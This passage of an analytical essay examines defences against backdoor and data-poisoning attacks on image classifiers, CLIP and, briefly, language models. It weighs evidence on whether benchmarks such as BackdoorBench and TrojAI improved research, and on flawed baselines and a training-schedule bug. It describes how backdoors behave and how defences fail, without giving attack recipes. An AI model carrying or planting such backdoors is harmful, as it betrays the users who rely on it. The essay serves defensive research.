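- DeDe, which filters incoming images, seemed to lower the ASR on the ResNet-50 from 87.1% to 17.7%. But it accepted only 21% of clean images, and 96% of the triggered images it accepted still activated the backdoor.
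- CLIP-Inspector flagged all five backdoored versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. After repair, the ASR was 2.2% and clean accuracy 95.1%.

Judging by the figures, DeDe accepted about 18% of triggered images and 21% of clean ones. A filter that rejected images at random would have done nearly as well, so DeDe's low ASR has little to do with recognising triggers. CLIP-Inspector did succeed, but it works only on CLIP-type models, and the researchers had to adapt it to their setup.

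*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) is more encouraging. Its defence, CLIPGuard, finds and cleans the part of an incoming image that affects CLIP's output most suspiciously, without access to the model's weights or any clean images. On subsets of ImageNet, it reduced the average ASR from 97.5% to 4.9% for attacks with a single target class. For attacks that map each class to a different one, the ASR fell from 87.4% to 5.8%. These results come from CLIPGuard's own developers, and searching for suspicious regions may work better against patches than against a trigger such as Blended that covers the whole image.

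*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) presents a defence developed mainly for models that write text about images, and tests it on ImageNet-1K classification with a large version of CLIP, using the default settings. It also tests the defence with clean data that did not match the attacker's. Both tests address weaknesses that Abad and colleagues found in earlier papers, although the ImageNet test used only the BadNets attack.

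Detectors face the same problem. Detectors submitted to TrojAI often did badly on models from a different round, even when the triggers were similar. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used more than 30,000 models to examine detectors that need no clean images. Despite strong reported results, the existing methods failed on most pretrained models. The researchers improved these methods but found that serious weaknesses remained. They then built a detector that also uses how quickly a model converges in training. It outperformed the existing methods, but the researchers still consider detection an open problem.

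The newer studies therefore agree with Abad and colleagues that a good score on small convolutional networks doesn't guarantee a good score elsewhere. They don't show that defences can't work on large models. CLIP-Inspector and CLIPGuard both do well on CLIP, though they were designed for that kind of model. A CIFAR-10 ranking couldn't have predicted their success or MARTINI's failure.

### What better tests would cost

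Abad and colleagues make eleven recommendations. They ask researchers to publish their code and to choose varied datasets, networks and attacks instead of adding more of the same. They also ask for a defence's effect on clean models to be reported, along with running time on the same hardware with and without the defence. Researchers should, in their view, always include an adaptive attacker and repeat each test. When Abad and colleagues ran BadNets ten times on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 at a ratio of 0.5%, the ASR varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences.

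Their guidelines allow two fair ways to choose settings when comparing defences. Researchers can use the default settings for every defence, including their own, or tune each defence with the same effort. The second is fairer to older methods, but the tuning should be limited to what a defender could do without triggered images.

Following all this advice would take a lot of computing time. The 2,798 successful runs took about an hour and a half each on average. Repeating every run ten times would take more than four and a half years on the same hardware. Including preparation and failed attempts, the study used up a full year's computing allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

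To reduce this work, Abad and colleagues propose a public list of verified baseline results that every new paper would have to report. Researchers could then compare a new defence with old ones without running the old ones again. Such a list could cover fixed attacks on several datasets and networks, but not adaptive attacks, because someone has to design a new one for each defence.

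## Whether the benchmarks sped up research

For the settings they cover, BackdoorBench's leaderboard and downloadable models already provide the kind of baseline list that Abad and colleagues propose, so the benchmarks may well have made research on backdoored classifiers faster. For that claim to hold, five things have to be true:

1. Shared code and models made comparisons cheaper.
2. Researchers used them.
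3. Research then moved faster.
4. Defences got better, and not only more numerous.
5. The benchmarks caused at least part of the change.

There is good evidence that the benchmarks made comparisons take less work, but the evidence that they sped up research is weak, partly because the field was already growing quickly when BackdoorBench appeared.

### What a researcher saves

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), which introduces the defence SAU, takes its attacks and their settings from BackdoorBench. It tests SAU and six older defences against seven attacks, using three datasets and two networks. One of the attacks, SIG, can reach the paper's poisoning ratio of 10% only on CIFAR-10, which leaves 38 backdoored models. Someone starting from scratch would need 38 runs to train the models, 228 to apply the six older defences and 38 to apply SAU, for a total of 304.

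The table estimates the computing time at an hour and a half per run, the average in the experiments of Abad and colleagues.

| What the researcher reuses | Runs left | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 304 | 19 days |
| The backdoored models | 266 | 17 days |
| The backdoored models and the older defences' scores | 38 | 2.4 days |

The times are approximate because the average includes runs on ImageNet-1K, which take longer than runs on small images, and because training a model usually takes longer than repairing one. Still, using the published models alone saves only an eighth of the runs. Most of the saving comes from copying the older defences' scores, which is safe only if every setting matches.

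Shared code also saves programming time, though it is hard to say how much. About 80% of the defence papers in the survey by Abad and colleagues come with source code, so researchers could compare methods without a benchmark, but they would have to make each program work with the same images and models.

The benchmarks save less work for some projects. Defences such as ABL train their own model, so they can use the published poisoned images but not the published models. An adaptive attack always needs new models. For *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) wanted to run defences on models without a backdoor, but BackdoorBench's code does not accept a poisoning ratio of zero. They had to train their own models with at most ten poisoned images each and kept only those with an ASR below 5%.

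### Who uses the benchmarks

Xu and colleagues read 48 defence papers that cite BackdoorBench. For comparison, the nine conferences that Abad and colleagues surveyed published 135 defence papers from 2023 to 2025. These figures don't give an adoption rate, because the two groups may overlap only partly and a paper can cite a benchmark without using its code.

Studies that re-examine existing defences rely heavily on BackdoorBench. Min et al., Dunnett et al. and Wei et al. all ran their tests with its code, and Xu et al. used its training pipeline and leaderboard. Abad et al. instead used the code written by each defence's inventors.

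Papers that introduce a new defence vary more in how closely they follow BackdoorBench. The SAU paper, which comes largely from BackdoorBench's team, follows it closely and uses its recommended settings for the older defences. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, from August 2026, runs its main tests on WRN-16-1, a small network that BackdoorBench does not include, and reports clean accuracy and ASR but no DER. These examples show that adoption is uneven, but they are not a random sample, so they do not show how common it is.

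TrojAI's publication counts provide little evidence of whether others used the benchmark, mainly because the programme's own teams wrote the papers. Reese and colleagues list 127 publications by its research and test teams and note that the list is incomplete. Kristopher Reese, the programme's manager, spoke of "a bit more than 150 publications" in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. Only about 70 of the 127 titles mention backdoors, trojans or poisoning. Others are about recurrent neural networks or decompiling software.

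Reese told SIGNAL Media that TrojAI's data had become a standard for much of the research on poisoning attacks. He gave the example of the Alan Turing Institute, which used the data to develop a kind of firewall for AI models, although it was not part of the programme. That work was on reinforcement learning, however, not image classifiers.

In the more modest final report, Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped to engage the research community more than they did, although the datasets gave researchers around the world material to work with. The organisers had good reason to present the programme as a success, so this admission probably deserves more weight than the claim about a standard. The effort of entering the contest may have put some outsiders off.

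### Papers per year

Abad and colleagues counted defence papers at nine leading conferences on AI and security. Their 2025 count excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, so the last column excludes NeurIPS for every year.

| Year | Defence papers at all nine conferences | Without NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 3 | 2 |
| 2020 | 3 | 3 |
| 2021 | 15 | 11 |
| 2022 | 24 | 14 |
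| 2023 | 51 | 34 |
| 2024 | 48 | 36 |
| 2025 (incomplete) | 36 | 36 |

The number of papers rose fivefold from 2020 to 2021, before BackdoorBench existed, though it started from only three. TrojAI and TrojanZoo both date from 2020 and could have contributed to the rise.

The jump from 24 papers in 2022 to 51 in 2023 fits the claim better, because BackdoorBench came out in June 2022. But conferences choose their papers months before they meet, and the research takes months more, so work on many of the 2023 papers probably began before BackdoorBench was available. Excluding NeurIPS, the count then barely rose, from 34 in 2023 to 36 in each of the next two years, when more researchers should have been benefiting from the shared code. Interest may have moved to language models, which could hide a benefit.

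The counts have other weaknesses:

- Abad and colleagues did not adjust for the growth of the conferences themselves. That growth is unlikely to explain everything, though. Even if the conferences had doubled in size between 2021 and 2023, the share of papers on backdoor defences would have risen by 70%.
- The survey includes defences for text, graphs and other data, and papers on text became more common from 2022.
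- The table misses at least one paper. It has no defence paper from the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, but Reese and colleagues list one there, PICCOLO, which finds backdoors in language models.

A rising count also does not mean that each project took less time, since more people may simply have worked on the subject.

Wu and colleagues say they built BackdoorBench partly because research was moving so fast. Attacks and defences were already in a "rapid arms race", they write, and new methods appeared so quickly that their inventors compared them with only a few older ones. If so, the growth of the field helped produce the benchmark, and any growth after its release is not enough to establish how much the benchmark added.

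### From fine-tuning to FT-SAM

Defences based on fine-tuning show whether methods improved and how a benchmark can help. The first edition of BackdoorBench showed that plain fine-tuning removes some backdoors but fails against others, including Blended and LF. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, which introduced FT-SAM, starts from this result and investigates its cause.

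Its researchers took a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor and fine-tuned it on clean images for 100 passes. The ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. They then ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by how differently they responded to clean and triggered images. Fine-tuning had barely changed the weights of most neurons. The model already fitted the clean images well, so the gradients were small throughout. They were no larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor.

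FT-SAM forces larger changes by training the model to stay accurate even when its weights are disturbed:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\ L(w+\epsilon)$$

Here *L* is the error on clean images, *w* the weights, ε the disturbance and ρ its maximum size. The matrix *T*_w contains the absolute values of the weights, which allows larger disturbances where the weights are larger. At each step, FT-SAM finds the disturbance that raises the error most, calculates the gradient at the disturbed weights and uses it to update the original ones. The neurons that tend to contribute to the backdoor therefore change most.

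SAU instead looks for altered images that get the same wrong label from both the backdoored model and the model being repaired. These include any image whose trigger still works on the model being repaired, as long as the trigger is within the range of changes SAU considers. SAU then trains that model to label these images correctly, or at least differently from the backdoored model.

The next table compares the three defences on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18, a poisoning ratio of 10%, and clean images equal to 5% of the training set. Each cell gives clean accuracy and ASR in per cent, then the DER. The SAU figures come from the SAU paper and the others from the FT-SAM paper.

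| Attack | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.29 / 1.70 / 0.953 | 92.21 / 1.63 / 0.961 | 89.31 / 1.53 / 0.957 |
| Blended | 92.48 / 82.22 / 0.573 | 92.44 / 4.91 / 0.959 | 90.96 / 6.14 / 0.956 |
| Input-aware | 93.00 / 65.85 / 0.657 | 93.76 / 1.07 / 0.985 | 91.59 / 1.27 / 0.985 |
| LF | 92.37 / 93.89 / 0.523 | 91.07 / 3.81 / 0.967 | 90.32 / 4.18 / 0.961 |
| SIG | 90.47 / 5.74 / 0.961 | 91.16 / 0.80 / 0.985 | 88.56 / 1.67 / 0.983 |
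| Average | 91.7 / 49.9 / 0.733 | 92.1 / 2.4 / 0.971 | 90.1 / 3.0 / 0.969 |

FT-SAM clearly improves on plain fine-tuning, which failed against three of the five attacks. SAU does not improve on FT-SAM. Its ASR is about the same and its clean accuracy is about 2 points lower, although the two papers tested separately trained models. The SAU paper compares SAU with six older defences but not with FT-SAM, so each of these 2023 papers could report the best average DER in its own comparison.

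Progress also looks smaller when FT-SAM is compared with the best earlier method, I-BAU. Across all ten attacks in the FT-SAM paper, the average ASR was 38.81% after fine-tuning, 5.73% after I-BAU and 2.47% after FT-SAM. I-BAU, which appeared in 2021, before BackdoorBench, therefore achieved about nine tenths of FT-SAM's reduction relative to fine-tuning. FT-SAM's main advantage was its clean accuracy of 92.10%, compared with 88.19% for I-BAU.

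PDB, a later defence, did well on the smaller datasets in the tests by Abad and colleagues, but it does not directly continue this line of work. FT-SAM and SAU repair a model that someone else has trained, whereas PDB adds its own backdoor during training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) classifies PDB as a proactive defence, which assumes a stronger defender. A better score for PDB could therefore come from the defender's extra control rather than a better method.

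The SAU paper also shows that testing on a common set of attacks can expose a defense's weaknesses. SAU stopped WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. WaNet's largest change to a pixel averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 but 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, well above the limit of 0.2 in SAU's search. I-BAU shares this weakness because it also searches within a limited range of image changes.

### Same settings, different baselines

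The two papers use the same dataset, network, poisoning ratio and amount of clean data. If matching these settings were enough to standardise a test, the papers should report similar scores for the older defences. The table gives the average ASR, in per cent, over the seven attacks common to both papers.

| Defence | FT-SAM paper | SAU paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 96.9 |
| Fine-Pruning | 9.9 | 52.3 |
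| Neural Cleanse | 82.4 | 30.0 |
| ANP | 30.5 | 32.8 |

Fine-Pruning looks strong in one paper and weak in the other, and the reverse is true of Neural Cleanse. ANP's averages are close in the two papers, but only because large differences on individual attacks cancel out. With ANP applied, the SIG attack succeeds 97.24% of the time in the FT-SAM paper and 36.42% in the SAU paper, while SSBA succeeds 16.18% of the time in the FT-SAM paper and 60.17% in the SAU paper.

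The result reported for a baseline affects how much a new defence appears to improve on it. With Fine-Pruning, the ASR of Blended is 8.32% in the FT-SAM paper and 99.26% in the SAU paper. FT-SAM therefore raises the DER on this attack only from 0.943 to 0.959, while SAU raises it from 0.502 to 0.956. Most of the difference between these gains comes from the baseline. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports an ASR of 0.88% for Blended with Fine-Pruning, but on a much less accurate classifier.

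The undefended models do not differ enough to explain such gaps. Their largest difference in ASR is for WaNet, with 98.90% in the FT-SAM paper and 89.73% in the SAU paper. The gaps more likely come from different settings for the older defences. The SAU paper used BackdoorBench's recommended settings and probably also the models BackdoorBench published. Its undefended BadNets model has a clean accuracy of 91.32%, the same as Xu and colleagues report for BackdoorBench's model, while the FT-SAM paper's model has 91.82%.

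Some of the apparent progress in the headline results of successive papers could therefore come from changes of baseline. The benchmark can prevent this only if researchers use the same models and defence settings, as well as the same dataset and poisoning ratio.

### A flaw that spread with the code

Reuse also spreads mistakes. Training usually starts with a high *learning rate*, the size of each weight change, and lowers it so that the model can settle. For most attacks, BackdoorBench lowers the rate gradually over 100 passes through the data. But Xu and colleagues found that for WaNet, Input-aware and BppAttack, the first reduction is scheduled for pass 100, when training ends, so the rate never falls. The original code for these attacks trained for 600 to 1,000 passes, and BackdoorBench shortened the training but kept the old schedule.

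On the public leaderboard, these models have the lowest clean accuracy in 30 of 31 groups of CIFAR results at poisoning ratios up to 5%. Fine-tuning then raises their accuracy, which makes it look as if removing the backdoor improved the model.

To test this, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. They used models trained with almost no poisoned images, so there was no backdoor to remove. The last column gives the average effect of fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD.

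| Training recipe | Learning rate | Clean accuracy before the defence | Change after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, original | Never falls | 91.50% | +1.84 points |
| WaNet, swapped | Falls gradually | 94.18% | −0.78 points |
| BadNets, original | Falls gradually | 93.71% | −0.50 points |
| BadNets, swapped | Never falls | 91.09% | +2.08 points |

The gain follows the training schedule, not the attack. The Input-aware results in the two 2023 papers also fit this pattern. In the SAU paper, NAD raises the undefended model from 90.67% to 93.18%. In the FT-SAM paper, fine-tuning lowers it from 94.03% to 93.00%. The FT-SAM paper probably used a different training schedule.

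The damage to published research seems limited. Of the 48 papers, Xu and colleagues found two, on the defences TSBD and CGD, whose claim to remove backdoors without losing accuracy depends decisively on the affected models. When they ran both defences on models without a backdoor, accuracy still rose, and the gains were 38% and 66% as large as on the backdoored models. For a third paper, on PDB, they found only a correlation. One person read all the papers, so a second reading could change the counts. Rankings of defences against a single attack are unaffected because every defence starts from the same model.

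The DER hid the problem because it counts any rise in clean accuracy as zero, as it did in 13 of 15 leaderboard results for the affected models. Someone might have checked the schedule sooner if the published score had shown an unexpected gain.

Xu and colleagues also question what the loss of clean accuracy measures. In their tests with BadNets on CIFAR-10, seven of eight defences lowered the accuracy of models without a backdoor, by amounts ranging from 0.13 points for fine-tuning to 5.70 for I-BAU. The eighth, ABL, ruined most of the models. SAU and I-BAU lowered accuracy more on these models than on backdoored ones, so their usual loss of accuracy cannot be attributed to removing the backdoor.

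### Other explanations for the growth

FT-SAM is the best evidence that a benchmark caused an improvement, because its researchers set out to explain a failure that BackdoorBench had documented. But three of the five researchers, Zhu, Wei and Wu, had also worked on BackdoorBench. They might have noticed the failure in their own experiments even if they hadn't published a benchmark.

Image classifiers would have attracted researchers even without a benchmark. They are small and need little compute to train. Each image has one correct label, so a program can count successful attacks without human judgement. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI began with images because researchers already used them widely to study adversarial examples. Pixels are numbers that a program can adjust gradually, so it can calculate how a small change to each one affects the output, which also helps in searching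 for a trigger. Text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), so it can't be adjusted gradually in this way.

Funding is another possible cause, because TrojAI paid for research as well as running a benchmark. Its list has 5 publications from 2020, 20 from 2021, 24 from 2022, and 35 each from 2023 and 2024. Several appeared at the conferences that Abad and colleagues surveyed. The effect of the funding cannot be separated from that of the benchmark using these counts.

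Text generation is a useful comparison because it lacks most of these advantages. According to *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), earlier research on backdoors focused mainly on vision and classification, and open-ended text generation remained underexplored. *BackdoorLLM* is described in the paper as the first comprehensive backdoor benchmark for models that generate text. It covers eight attack strategies and six architectures in just over 200 experiments, compared with BackdoorBench's 11,492 evaluations.

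The field without a benchmark fell behind, but this could have happened even if benchmarks had no effect on the speed of research. A subject that is expensive and hard to score would attract less research and also get its benchmarks later.

TrojAI helps separate these explanations because the same programme built test sets for several kinds of model. The figures below are from Reese and colleagues.

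| Kind of model | Models in the rounds | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 6,790 | 1,042 GB |
| Sentiment classifiers, which label a text | 3,672 | 54 GB |
| Large language models | 194 | 815 GB |

Sentiment classifiers take text as input, which is as hard to adjust gradually as a language model's input. The programme still built thousands of them, because each is small and returns a single label. Model size and ease of scoring therefore seem to matter more for building a benchmark than whether the input is an image. Inputs that can be adjusted gradually matter more for some defences, especially those that reconstruct triggers.

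The same organisers had far less material when they ran the same kind of contest for large language models. The April 2024 round had only 12 test models, and four teams reached a perfect AUC of 1, so the test could not rank them. The organisers also made text generation more like classification by giving each backdoor in that round a fixed output phrase, which a program could check. They could not have started much earlier, because they depended on open models such as Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023.

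These figures suggest that the practical advantages of classifiers explain much of the head start, though the benchmarks may also have had an effect. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar projects with and without the shared code, for example by the number of months from first experiment to submission.

Researchers may also have used the time they saved to test more broadly rather than to publish sooner. Most papers in the survey by Abad and colleagues test a defence against one to five attacks, while the SAU paper tests against seven and the FT-SAM paper against ten. These are only two papers, and both come largely from the benchmark's own team, but broader testing would be a benefit that does not show up in a count of papers.

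### Faster publication and better defence

Critics can accept that research has become faster and still doubt that users are safer. Abad and colleagues argue that current testing creates a false sense of security. Most papers do not discuss how a defence affects a model without a backdoor, although more have begun to. Researchers also use inconsistent names for the same measures and introduce new ones without a clear reason. As a result, they can publish many defences a year without anyone knowing which to use.

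Results under stricter tests support the critics. FT-SAM had a high DER, but the backdoor still returned in experiments by Min and colleagues. Dunnett and colleagues found that newer methods improved on those of 2018 by less than most of the original papers had claimed.

In November 2025, Abad and colleagues still called for "more comprehensive and standardized benchmarking". Their claim that researchers have no framework for evaluating the different aspects of a defence is too strong, because BackdoorBench has offered common code, scores and a leaderboard since 2022. But it does not cover ImageNet-1K, and its main scores do not include running time or the effect on clean models, which Abad and colleagues want every paper to report. Their complaint is therefore partly about gaps in BackdoorBench and partly about researchers not using it.

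There is stronger evidence that the benchmarks sped up the checking of defences than the invention of new ones. Several of the studies that exposed weaknesses in published defences used BackdoorBench's code. Because the settings and the leaderboard were public, Xu and colleagues could trace a misleading gain in accuracy to three configuration entries. They could then repeat the training with only those entries changed. If every paper had used its own private setup, the same mistake would have affected fewer results, but outsiders would have had little chance of finding it.
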